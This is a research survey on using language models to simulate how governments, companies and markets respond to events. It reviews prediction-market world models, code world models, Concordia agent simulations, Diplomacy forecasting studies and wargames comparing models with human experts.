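*Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) models a part of society that does have a daily record, prices in prediction markets. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 40%. In the Social World Model, a state is a question and its recent daily prices, and the events are news stories. The model therefore predicts how expectations change, for example how a central banker's speech changes the expected chance of a rate rise.

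Two fine-tuned language models share the work. One, the attributor, reads each recent story and estimates the probability that this story will drive the next price change. It also gives a probability that no story will. The other model predicts how far the price would move if a given story were the driver. The forecast adds up these effects, each multiplied by its weight:

next price = current price + Σ (weight of story × predicted effect of story)

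Suppose the price is 0.40. Story A has a weight of 0.3 and a predicted effect of +0.10, and story B has a weight of 0.1 and an effect of −0.05. The remaining weight of 0.6 goes to "no event", which has no effect. The forecast is 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × (−0.05) + 0.6 × 0 = 0.425.

Under the model's assumption that at most one story drives each change, the price will rise to 0.50, fall to 0.35 or stay at 0.40. The forecast of 0.425 is the weighted average of these outcomes. An average is fine for a one-day forecast but a poor starting point for the next step of a rollout, because repeated averaging smooths away the sudden jumps that distinguish one future from another. A rollout should instead pick one of the three outcomes at random, using the weights as probabilities.

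No dataset records which story moved a price, so Yu and colleagues gave a much larger language model the news and the actual price change, and had it score how likely each story was to have caused the change. They then trained the attributor to predict these scores without access to the price change.

The data cover about 12,800 price changes in some 3,200 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket from December 2022 to January 2026. Yu and colleagues trained on changes before 1 November 2025 and tested on later ones. The language model they fine-tuned came out in April 2025, so its original training text could not contain the test outcomes. They also removed most days on which prices barely moved, because a forecast of "no change" would have done very well on those.

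The table compares the Social World Model with GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model that received the same prices and news. "Direction right" covers only cases where the price moved, and a forecast of no change counts as wrong. The scaled error is the total error divided by the error of always forecasting no change, so a score below 1 beats that baseline.

| Test cases | Direction right: Social World Model | Direction right: GPT-5.5 | Scaled error: Social World Model | Scaled error: GPT-5.5 |
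|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, all | 58.9% | 56.4% | 1.013 | 0.997 |
| Kalshi, traced to news | 84.5% | 71.1% | 0.800 | 1.004 |
| Polymarket, all | 53.5% | 33.7% | 1.141 | 0.985 |
| Polymarket, traced to news | 68.5% | 53.4% | 0.933 | 0.895 |

The 84.5% applies to only about a fifth of the Kalshi cases. The larger language model picked these cases after seeing what the price did, and was instructed to give a score of zero to any story that pointed the other way. The subset therefore contains cases where the news and the price agreed, and a forecaster cannot know in advance which cases those will be. Across all cases, the Social World Model did slightly worse than the no-change baseline on Kalshi and clearly worse on Polymarket. Some programs that used only past prices also got the direction right more often than the Social World Model on Polymarket, in up to 59% of cases.

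Yu and colleagues then replaced the attributor's weights with weights assigned in hindsight. The scaled error on all Kalshi cases fell from 1.013 to 0.915, and on Polymarket from 1.141 to 0.980. They conclude that the model predicts effects well when it is given the event that matters, and that the main difficulty is identifying that event. A typical case comes with ten or more stories, most of them irrelevant, and the attributor has to weigh them before the price moves. On Kalshi its top three included the story chosen in hindsight 88% of the time, which suggests that it can often find the relevant story but has difficulty predicting whether the story will move the price at all. The test overstates the accuracy of the effect predictions, because the hindsight weights contain information about the outcome.

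The hindsight scores are unreliable. In one case, the larger model attributed a sharp fall in the estimated chance of a high Ethereum price to an article reporting that Ethereum's price was flat. It also attributed both rises and falls in other Ethereum markets to the same article.

A user can also skip the attributor and ask about a hypothetical event, as a tree search would need to. When the hypothetical was a 30% fall in oil prices, the model lowered its estimate of the chance of a Japanese rate rise by 16 percentage points, which makes sense because cheaper oil reduces inflation. But it also lowered the estimate by 13 points when the hypothetical was that a weak yen had brought companies record profits, even though a weak yen makes imports more expensive and puts pressure on the central bank to raise rates. Questions about new kinds of AI law would involve similar chains of cause and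 effect, with fewer past cases to learn from.

A more basic gap for a twelve-month forecast is that the Social World Model takes news as input but does not generate it. It could be one component of the simulation, estimating how expectations respond to an event that another component has generated.

Long rollouts also accumulate errors. If each step has a probability ε of going wrong, the chance that t steps in a row are all correct is (1 − ε)^t, so a 5% error rate per month leaves a 54% chance that a whole year is correct. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) measured this in three small artificial worlds with known rules: a software project, an orchard and a hospital queue. A language model predicting one step at a time made at least one mistake in each of 24 twenty-step rollouts, while programs written by a language model made none.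 The language models were small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so larger ones would probably make fewer mistakes. A forecast can also be right overall despite some wrong details, as long as they don't change what happens later.

### Writing the simulator as code

A program applies the same rules at step twenty as at step one, and people can read it to see what those rules are. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write such programs for ten two-player games. Their method works as follows:

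1. The system plays five games at random and records the positions, moves and rewards.
2. The language model reads these records and a description of the rules. It then writes Python functions that list the legal moves, return the position after a move, and detect the end of the game and the winner.
3. Each recorded step becomes a unit test, a small automatic check that the code returns the position that really followed.
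4. When a test fails, the error message goes back to the language model, which repairs the code. The system keeps several versions and mostly chooses to repair those that pass many tests or have had few repairs. It stops when every test passes or it runs out of attempts.
5. During play, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses the finished program to look ahead, with 1,000 simulations before each move.

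The combination of code and search also played against Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its moves directly. It beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games, including three of the four that the researchers had invented so that no language model could have read about them. Gemini had also written the programs, so the advantage came from using the language model to write the rules and search to choose the moves. In the five games without hidden information, search played about as well with these programs as with the real rules.

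Gin rummy was the hardest game to write code for. Its scoring involves several stages with special cases, and after 500 calls to the language model the code still passed only about four-fifths of its tests. The program did well against Gemini mainly because Gemini often forfeited.

Games with hidden cards need an extra function that estimates the hidden part of the state from what a player has seen. If the recorded games reveal the cards afterwards, the system can test each hidden step. Otherwise, it can only check that the estimates are consistent with the player's own observations. In a bargaining game, the share of new cases that passed this check fell from 100% to 67% when the records no longer revealed what was hidden, although the program's playing strength held up fairly well. Political records usually don't reveal what was hidden either, since cabinet discussions and company plans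 may stay secret for decades.

A society has no complete rulebook for a language model to translate. Constitutions and parliamentary procedures set out who may pass a law and by what majority, but not how many incidents it takes before a cabinet decides to act. Unit tests also can't check a society's transitions as they can a game's. In chess, the same position and move always lead to the same next position, and in a dice game the odds are known. After a serious AI incident, one government may issue an order and another may wait, and neither result shows that a 30% forecast was wrong. In a game, the system can also play another random round whenever it needs more data, but there have been few major AI releases and nobody can replay them. Even passing the tests would not be enough. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a program with a perfect test score still lost games because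 it lacked one rare but decisive rule.

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, write world models from descriptions of nine simple games. The language models worked without sample games or repairs, and with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Of the 135 resulting world models, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 exactly matched the researchers' own version. The most common error was adding things that did not belong. Some mismatches may be harmless, because two programs can divide the same game into different states.

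The same researchers also tried open-ended situations, which have no single correct model. In one, a robot is arranging seats for a corporate dinner in Riyadh. The host wants men and women to sit together, but a staff member says the venue prefers to separate them. Given this description, two language models produced different maps of what could happen next. The choice of language model can therefore change which futures are possible in a simulation before it starts.

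Li and colleagues' chart of the research area shows no executable world models of social behaviour. For questions about AI, code is better suited to the parts that follow rules, such as election dates and the stages of a bill.

### Agents and a narrator

The third method splits the transition into decisions and consequences. The best-known general tool for this is Concordia, free software from Google DeepMind. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes its design, which is based on tabletop role-playing games and includes a Game Master like the one in Forethought's planner.

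Each Concordia agent stores memories. Before acting, it uses a language model to work out what kind of situation this is, what kind of person it is, and what such a person would do. It then describes its intended action in ordinary English. The Game Master, also built on a language model, decides what actually happens and tells the agents who would notice. It keeps exact counts of certain quantities, such as money or votes, called grounded variables. If an agent tries to spend more than it has, the Game Master rejects the action.

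The later version in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) also lets an agent represent a company, a government agency or a court. Builders can write any part of the Game Master in ordinary code and leave the rest to the language model. For the release question from the first section, code could count the votes on a bill while the language model judged how a parliamentary hearing went.

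This arrangement lets each actor have its own aims and information. For example, the company can know about a dangerous flaw that the government has not discovered, whereas a single model predicting the whole next state might have the government act as if it knew. A tree search can also branch on each actor's decision, and a reader can see whether an odd result came from an actor or from the Game Master. The agents may still choose differently from real governments and companies, particularly when they have to act without knowing their rivals' moves.

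Simulating actors this way takes many calls to the language model. Suppose a simulation has three actors, and each needs four calls a month: one for each of the three questions and one for the decision. The Game Master needs another four, to describe the situation, settle the outcome, inform the actors and update the accounts. That makes 16 calls a month, 192 a year and 192,000 for 1,000 year-long rollouts. Asking a single model for each next state would take 12,000 calls. Writing a program might take a few hundred calls, after which each rollout takes very little computation. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest using simple agents for large economic forecasts and reserving elaborate ones for small groups.

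They also warn that a scenario designed to tell a good story will lose some of the consistency that a realistic simulation needs. This matters for forecasts because language models have learned from a lot of fiction and news, in which something important usually happens. In a realistic simulation of politics, many months should pass with no important event.

Other assumptions are harder to spot. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) used Concordia to repeat three classic psychology experiments with agents that reasoned according to well-known theories of attitude change. In one of the original experiments, researchers told people they would have to eat a dead worm, made them wait ten minutes and then offered them a harmless task instead. Eighty per cent ate the worm anyway. In early simulations, many agents objected on grounds of animal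 welfare or research ethics, and some saw the worm as a source of protein. Another experiment depends on people being bored by turning pegs on a board, but the agents treated the task as a meditation exercise.

Matyas and colleagues had to adjust the scenes by hand to get the known results. They gave the agents memories, for example that the pegs were tedious or that the agent had no ethical concerns about the study. The starting location also mattered, because agents that began the day in a library tended to think like researchers. After the adjustments, between 60% and 86% of the agents ate the worm, depending on the theory. Agents that used the same language model without a theory never ate it.

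The researchers regard this tuning as a useful part of the method, since every adjustment reveals a condition that the original theory left out. But they knew what the agents were supposed to do and could keep adjusting them until they did it. A forecaster would have no such target, because nobody knows how a cabinet will react to next year's AI models. If the language model's responses reflect different attitudes to technology from those of real ministers, the forecast may reflect them too.

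The Game Master can influence results even when instructed to stay neutral. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) used Concordia to simulate governments in which each agent was an institution, such as a treasury or a parliament. The Game Master could only react and was not allowed to introduce corruption. The study counted the runs in which agents broke rules or abused their power. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the institutions, this happened in 10% of runs under a "socialist" structure and 80% under a US-style federal one. With the small model Qwen3.5-4b, it happened in every run under every structure.

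S P and Kumaraguru concede that the Game Master may have contributed to the difference between the structures by how it passed on messages and settled disputes. Running the same agents in other software would help to test this, but S P and Kumaraguru do not yet have comparable results from their second version. The narrator could also affect a forecaster's comparison of two laws, so it makes sense to try more than one narrator and more than one language model before trusting a difference between them.

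### Choosing what the state records

With any of these methods, the builder has to decide what the state contains. If the state for the release question omits whether the government already has the legal power to block a model, the simulation will treat a cabinet that can act immediately the same as one that must first get a law through parliament. The builder can find such gaps by looking for two situations that have the same description but should lead to different next steps.

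A first version of the state for that question might contain these variables:

| Variable | Possible values | Why the simulation needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | None, proposed, in force | Answers the question |
| Legal power to restrict | Yes or no | Determines whether an order needs a new law |
| Company's own measures | None, extra safeguards, withdrawal | Separates voluntary steps from binding ones |
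| Lead over earlier models | Difference in test scores | Affects both misuse and official concern |
| Serious incidents | Number in each of the last six months | Shows whether the problem is growing |
| Public concern | Share of people in polls | Affects the political cost of waiting |
| Next election | Months away | Changes how soon ministers want results |

The simulation should keep a history of when incidents happened, because a government may respond differently to five incidents in one week than to five over half a year. The Social World Model includes 16 days of prices for a similar reason, although most of the benefit came from the last four days. Every variable should also have a value that someone could look up for past releases, because the builder needs those values to start the simulation in the past and compare its forecasts with what happened.

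Each variable added to the state needs its own transitions, which the model can also get wrong. Vezhnevets et al. (2023) recommend making as few modelling choices as possible and keeping them general, because complicated models tend to fail in new situations. A different question may also need an entirely different state. Luo (2026), in *From Topology to Trajectory*, represents the semiconductor supply chain as six organisations, seven links between them, stock levels and news about government policy. This state could be a starting point for asking how an export ban would affect the supply of AI chips, though Luo tested the system only in an artificial supply chain built for the purpose. The state has no variables for public opinion or elections, so the system could not predict whether a government would impose the ban.

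The format also matters. Free text can record an unexpected event but makes it easy for facts to disappear or contradict each other. Li and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a predicted state closely resembles the true one but lacks the one detail that the next decision depends on. For example, a summary of a cyberattack might be accurate but omit which company's model the attackers used. A record with fixed fields, plus a short text field for everything else, reduces this risk.

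At each step, the language model can propose changes to the record instead of rewriting all of it, and ordinary code can check those changes before applying them. For example, if the model moves a bill from "proposed" to "in force" without a vote, the code rejects the change and prompts the model again. Li and colleagues regard combinations of code and language models as promising but little explored.

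Two careful builders could still choose different variables. To see how much the forecast depends on the builders' choices, a second team can build the simulation again, ideally without knowing what the first team chose, and compare the two forecasts.

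## Predicting what governments, companies and rivals will do

Even a state that records every fact that matters this month can't determine what happens next month, because that depends on what ministers, executives and foreign rivals decide in the meantime. Each of them acts without knowing what the others are about to do. The simulation therefore needs a policy for choosing the actions of each strategic actor, meaning each government, company or other party whose choices it models individually. These policies are harder to get right than the rules for what follows from the choices, and researchers have found ways to test the policies separately.

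### Separating choices from consequences

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, measured the two kinds of error separately. An "event world", in their terms, has several actors, can change while any one of them does nothing, and is visible only through a log of events. The researchers take the side of one actor, the agent, and set a language model two tasks. In Task J (for "joint action"), the model receives the log and the actions that all the actors took next, and predicts the result. In Task S it receives the log and the agent's own action, so it also has to anticipate everyone else. One equation links the tasks:

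P(result | log, own action) = Σ P(others' actions | log, own action) × P(result | log, all actions)

The sum runs over every combination of actions the others might take. Task J tests only the last factor, the world's response, while Task S tests the whole product.

Suppose a company launches a powerful model and wants to know the chance that it will be off the market within a month. There is a 10% chance that the government orders the company to withdraw it. The model comes off the market 80% of the time after an order and 5% of the time without one, because the company may withdraw it anyway. The overall chance is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 12.5%. If the model actually comes off the market 90% of the time after an order, the answer rises by only one point, but it rises to 27.5% if the government is three times more likely to issue an order than assumed.

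The first event world is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret, and the game carries them all out at once. Together, the orders fully determine the next board, so all the uncertainty in Task S comes from the other players. The data contain 940,000 transitions from games between people who could not negotiate. The second event world is the prediction market Polymarket, which supplied about a million one-hour price changes. Prices there remain uncertain even given every trader's orders, because the log omits the offers waiting to be filled.

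Ni and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B (1.7 and 8 billion parameters), on 20,000 examples from each world. They also prompted OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol without fine-tuning. The table gives percentages for the larger fine-tuned model and the stronger prompted one. The unit score gives partial credit for each correctly placed army or fleet.

| What the model predicts | Qwen3-8B, all actions known | Qwen3-8B, own action only | GPT-6-Sol, all actions known | GPT-6-Sol, own action only |
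|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole next board | 65.1 | 20.8 | 40.5 | 7.5 |
| Whole board, when units move and fight | 30.8 | 1.8 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Whole board, other phases | 100.0 | 40.0 | 71.4 | 13.7 |
| Unit score | 97.7 | 84.3 | 96.3 | 83.3 |
| Polymarket price: up, down or unchanged | 65.5 | 60.2 | 54.6 | 48.5 |

Predicting the whole board is a strict test because one misplaced fleet makes the entire forecast count as wrong. DipNet, an older program trained on many more human games, correctly predicts 46% of the other players' individual orders. If a forecast had to get ten units right and the errors were independent, that accuracy would get all ten right on about one board in 2,400. Even an ideal forecaster would fail most of the time if human players are unpredictable, so the fall from 65.1% to 20.8% does not show how much room for improvement remains. The unit score is less strict, but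 a forecast that nothing moves scores 81.5, and Qwen3-8B scores less than three points higher than that without the others' orders.

The loss is smaller on Polymarket because the agent in most test cases has just placed a large order, which can itself move the price. Knowing the other traders' orders improved Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by about one percentage point in those cases, and by about 22 points when the agent did nothing. An outside analyst forecasting AI laws is like the agent that did nothing, because other people make all the decisions that matter.

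### What more data, size and history added

Training Qwen3-8B on 320,000 Diplomacy transitions instead of 20,000 raised the share of boards it predicted correctly to 93.8% when it was given every player's orders. When it was given only its own orders, the share rose from 20.8% to just 24.4%. The model had nearly mastered the rules but still could not predict what the other players would do. Model size made even less difference than training data, since a model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on 20,000 transitions and given only its own orders, predicted 20.5% of boards, almost as many as Qwen3-8B did with the same training data.

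Longer histories did little to improve whole-board predictions. GPT-6-Sol's score rose from 7.5% to 11.9% when it saw one previous phase, but was only 9.8% with ten. GPT-6-Luna got steadily worse as the history grew. History helped more with individual orders. Seeing three previous phases raised the share that Qwen3-1.7B predicted correctly from about 30% to 36%, though a gain of that size hardly changes a whole-board score.

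In a separate set of games with negotiation, Ni and colleagues gave the models the messages that the agent had sent and received. The fine-tuned model did no better with them. GPT-6-Sol gained about two points, but it still gained more than half of that when the researchers blanked out the text and showed only that messages existed. This is discouraging for predicting governments from their public statements, although Diplomacy players have unusually strong reasons to lie.

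### Rollouts, untaken actions and plans

Mistakes about other actors accumulate over a rollout. Ni and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 500 five-step chains from Diplomacy games. When the model was given everyone's real orders at each step, it ended with a unit score of 94.1, compared with 97.9 when the researchers also corrected the board after every step. When it was given only the agent's orders, it ended at 55.4, compared with 86.5 with corrections. A simulation that forecasts AI legislation twelve months ahead can't be corrected this way, because the real events haven't happened yet.

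On Polymarket, the researchers compared a single direct forecast of the price a day later with a rollout of 24 one-hour steps. Given only the agent's orders, Qwen3-8B got the direction right 59.0% of the time directly and 57.0% by rollout, even though the rollouts received new data on trading activity every hour. GPT-6-Luna got it right 43.2% of the time directly and 56.8% by rollout. Its direct forecasts did worse because they predicted an unchanged price in about a third of cases, while prices stayed unchanged in under 4%. Neither method had a smaller average error than simply forecasting no change, which was off by 0.99 cents, compared with at least 1.02 cents for every model.

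Comparing public policies requires predicting the effects of actions that nobody took. Such predictions can be checked in Diplomacy, where Ni and colleagues replaced the agent's orders, kept everyone else's fixed, and used the game's rules to calculate the true effect. In many cases the new orders led to the same board. Qwen3-8B still predicted a difference in 60% of those cases when it had to predict the other players' orders, and in 29% when it was given them. It probably predicted different moves by the other players each time, then attributed the resulting difference to the agent's choice.

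The same mistake could make a useless law look effective. If a rival company happens to delay its launch only in the rollouts with the law, the delay will look like an effect of the law. Analysts can reduce this error by using the same random draws with and without the law for every decision that the law could not yet have influenced. Later decisions should still be able to change in response to it. This method would not have fixed the prompted models, whose false effects became more common when they were given all the orders. These effects arose partly because the models often gave different answers to an identical prompt.

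Plans made in the simulated game also did worse in the real one. An agent played ten phases against copies of DipNet and succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centres, the territories that players compete for, as it started with. When Qwen3-8B simulated the game and predicted the opponents' moves, the agent succeeded in 82.8% of games. The same orders replayed under the real rules succeeded about half as often, in 42.2% of games. An agent that planned on the real board from the start succeeded in 65.0%. Some of the replayed orders' shortfall comes from following a fixed script, which cannot adapt when an opponent does something unexpected.

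The overconfidence grew when the agent chose between options. At each turn, it could propose several sets of orders and take the one the model rated highest. When the opponents' orders were known, proposing more sets improved the results, and a model trained on 320,000 transitions did nearly as well as the real rules. When the opponents' orders were unknown, proposing more sets raised the predicted gain but barely changed the real gain. The highest-rated option is often the one the model overrates most, and a tree search compares far more options than this agent did.

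Imagined games were still useful as training data. A small model trained on 1,000 successful real games succeeded in 47.5% of its test games. Adding 1,000 imagined games raised this to 53.5%, about the same as adding 1,000 real ones (54.0%). Training on 2,000 imagined games alone gave 47.5%. Each figure comes from only 200 test games, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Imagined opponents can apparently help with training if they are roughly plausible, but forecasting requires them to behave as the real ones would.

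### Playing well without predicting well

A program can also win without modelling its opponent correctly. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tests this with a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The opponents are programs with known rules, so the researchers know the exact probability of each next move and what the opponent believes about the other player. They can therefore score predictions of the opponent separately from the result of the game.

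Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on good moves improved its results as both hider and seeker against a sophisticated opponent. But its confidence about the opponent's next move had an average squared error of 0.131 in a small test, worse than the 0.052 it would have scored by saying 50% every time. GPT-5.4 had a related weakness. When it had to infer the opponent's beliefs from past moves, its estimates were less accurate than a constant guess. When it was told those beliefs, it picked the best action in 96% of decisions, up from 67%, though this test covered only 54 decisions. These results suggest that a simulated rival can reason from a minister's views when given them, but is likely to have trouble inferring them from the minister's past actions.

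A forecaster could run a similar test on past cabinet decisions whose private papers are now public. If predictions improve sharply once the model is given the papers, the simulation's main weakness is inferring what ministers think. If they stay poor, the simulation also mispredicts how ministers act on their views. The forecaster should score the predicted decision rather than the final outcome, because a simulation can reach the right outcome through two wrong decisions that cancel out.

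### Language models beside human players

Real crises are rare, so several studies have compared language models with people playing the same game. The largest, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), recruited 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised a US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan, first on when to open fire and then on how to respond after an AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. They could choose from 21 actions across the two moves. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams facing the same choices.

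GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models did not match them better. A match means that the study found no statistically significant difference in how often the model and the experts chose an action, and with 48 human teams it could have missed a fairly large difference. All three models were more likely than the experts to favour holding fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets.

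Describing every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the team's decisions. The members rarely disagreed, even when instructed to, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". In Snow Globe, by contrast, hawkish characters did start more wars, possibly because each leader has a separate prompt, whereas in the Lamparth simulation a single model wrote the whole team's conversation. Longer team conversations also led to more aggressive choices, so a builder may change the forecast unintentionally by choosing a setting such as conversation length.

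*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with groups of students in four crisis exercises. Each group played a country or organisation and picked one economic, one security and one political action per round. The models made the same choice as the students in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would match 17% to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round.

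Scores may have fallen between rounds because the students heard and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, while the published prompt asks a model for both rounds in one answer. It is also unclear what a good score would be, because two groups of students given the same country might also disagree half the time. The models' explanations are more informative than the scores. All six models leaned towards cooperation and stability and seldom argued in openly adversarial terms, which would make it harder for them to simulate a government that does.

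Experts noticed something similar in the George Mason University wargame, in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 military representatives from NATO countries. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. According to the National Security Institute, the AI combined legal claims, export cuts, staged media footage and deniable undersea operations in ways that the representatives and outside specialists on Russia recognised. It also split the allies over how to respond. But it never threatened to use nuclear weapons or made a disproportionate move, and its plans met none of the delays, corruption or garbled reports that hamper real governments. It also mistakenly offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland.

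The institute attributes some of this restraint to its own instructions, which penalised escalation and gave weights to Russian institutions but did not describe Putin's personal style. It also acknowledges that the accuracy of such behaviour is inherently difficult to validate.

A simulation meant for comparing policies may only need to get the direction of an effect right. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, tested whether language models can do this by repeating experiments on foreign-policy decisions, in which some people decided in groups of equals and others advised a leader. One experiment tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. With GPT-4o playing every participant, the effect had the same direction as in the human groups in five of six comparisons. In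 four of the six, the simulated and human results also matched in whether the effect was statistically significant.

The simulations were less reliable on details. In two of the three experiments, simulated members disagreed with each other less than people did. The simulations also missed all six cases in which a personal trait changed how strongly people responded, and produced eleven such effects that the human data did not support. On this evidence, a simulation might indicate that an incident makes governments more likely to act, but not which government will act first.

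### Whether the players need to be human

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played 21 nuclear crisis games against each other and used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them. Panda and Reddie (2026) object in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such results are data about language models, not about the people who would make the decisions. Wargames are meant to draw out human judgement, including professional habits that players may never put into words. Language models learn from published texts, and those on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and their private doubts seldom reach the training data.

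League and Dawson accept the main objection but reply that AI players should be compared with actual human players, who are few, expensive and idiosyncratic. Human players' moods also vary from day to day, and games push them to act when a real leader might wait. An experimenter can control an AI player's background and run hundreds of games in hours, but repetition cannot remove the biases that every copy of a model shares.

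League and Dawson's own games suggest that the design of a game can matter as much as the player. In their simulated border dispute, the two countries avoided war when they set their own aims, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instructed that country to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in other ways, so the importance of the design is still a hypothesis. It is nevertheless a reason to be careful with instructions such as "win the AI race" in forecasts about AI, because the instruction itself could cause reckless behavior that forecasters then report as a finding.

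A forecaster can avoid part of this dispute, because simulated actors only need to choose each action about as often as ministers do, even if they think differently. Real decisions can test whether they do. Research with human role-players is encouraging. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) compared forecasts of what the parties to eight real conflicts decided. Students using their own judgement were right 32% of the time and game theorists 31%, while groups of people who acted out the parties' roles together were right 62% of the time. In *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011), groups of novices role-playing nine conflicts were right 60% of the time. The players had little in common with the people they portrayed, so the interaction itself seems to have provided useful information. But with only eight or nine conflicts, a few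 well-chosen cases could account for much of the advantage.

We can't assume that language models would do as well, and testing them on famous events is not enough, because they have read how those events ended. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), a model that had read about the Cuban Missile Crisis generated the moves in it, and 93% of the resulting paths ended in de-escalation. League and Dawson saw the effect of such knowledge in a set of Napoleonic games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what else had happened.

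Regular decisions by a small group make a better test. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulated the committee that sets US interest rates, using agents that read economic reports, debate and vote. The simulation correctly predicted 93.75% of decisions at meetings in 2023 and 2024, which corresponds to 15 out of 16. It beat an earlier simulated committee and a statistical model, but prices in interest-rate futures usually anticipate these decisions and would be a harder baseline. The language model's training data may also have included the outcomes. Even if the result holds up, it may not carry over to cabinets deciding what to do about AI, which lack the committee's published mandate, fixed calendar and three basic options.

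### Setting up the actors

In each rollout, the simulation should draw every actor's action at random, using the probabilities in that actor's policy. Always choosing the most likely action instead can rule out the event being forecast. For example, if a government has a 3% chance of restricting a model in any month, no rollout would ever include a restriction. The draws should also be correlated when actors respond to the same news. One alarming incident may make both Britain and the EU more likely to act, and independent draws would understate the chance that both do.

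To estimate how likely an actor is to take each action, the builder can ask the language model for probabilities directly and compare them with how often similar actors took each action in the past. This is better than running the same prompt many times and counting the answers, because simulated people tend to agree with each other too much. The builder can measure the accuracy of the probabilities with the Brier score, using the forecast that the actor will repeat its last action as the baseline.

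Using models from several companies helps expose biases that repeated runs of one model cannot. If one model's simulated cabinet restricts AI in 10% of rollouts and another's does in 40%, the forecast depends heavily on the choice of model, and an average of 25% would hide this. Agreement between models is less informative than disagreement, because models learn from overlapping texts and may share biases. The six models that Solopova and colleagues tested agreed with each other slightly more than with the students.

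Fine-tuning a model on recorded decisions is the best-supported method. In Diplomacy, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B predicted 31% of the other players' orders, while the much stronger GPT-6-Sol predicted 21%, slightly worse than always guessing each unit's most common order. DipNet, trained on far more games, predicted 46%. The training examples should contain only what a forecaster will know at the time of the forecast. When Xie and colleagues trained a model with a description of its opponent and then removed the description, its error more than quadrupled. Training it further with the description missing from half the examples reduced that error by about a third.

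Governments have made only a handful of decisions to restrict an AI model, so a simulation's builders have far less training data for these decisions than for Diplomacy, which has thousands of recorded games. They could add decisions about other risky products, such as drug withdrawals and aircraft groundings, and hold some of them back to test whether the training helps. But regulators in those fields have long-standing powers to act, so a model trained on their decisions may predict that governments will restrict AI sooner than they would.

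## Searching the tree of possible futures

Plain rollouts draw every action and chance event according to its probability, so an analyst can estimate an outcome's probability by counting how often it occurs. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) explores some branches more than others to find the best move, and even a search that finds good moves can give badly wrong probabilities unless the builder changes how it treats the other actors.

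### Choices, predictions and chance

A tree of futures branches for three reasons, and each calls for its own way of combining the branches:

- The user's own choice. The search takes the branch with the highest value, because the user can decide to follow it.
- Another actor's choice. The search weights each branch by the probability that the actor's policy gives it.
- A chance event. The search weights each branch by its probability.

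A chess program assumes that its opponent will reply with a strong move. This is safe because a weaker move only helps the program. But a government cabinet may be divided, badly informed or pursuing aims that the simulation's builder never specified, so the action that the simulation rates best for the cabinet may not be the one it is most likely to take.

Different users may need to know different things about the same decision. A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know which option is best, while a ministry forecasting that decision wants to know how likely each option is.

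In a small version of the release question, the company releases its model now with probability 0.7 and otherwise delays it. The government then imposes a restriction with probability 0.5 after a release and 0.1 after a delay. The forecast is

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38.

If the search assumes that the company always takes its best action, the forecast is 0.50 when release looks more profitable and 0.10 when delay does. A tiny change in estimated profit could therefore move the forecast by 40 percentage points.

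MCTS also occasionally tries the option that looks worse, so its average falls in between. Suppose it sends 900 of 1,000 rollouts to release and 100 to delay. About 450 of the release rollouts and 10 of the delay rollouts end in a restriction, so the average is 0.46. But the 90% share depends on how good release looked for the company, how long the search ran and how the programmer set the exploration constant, so it is not the probability that the company releases.

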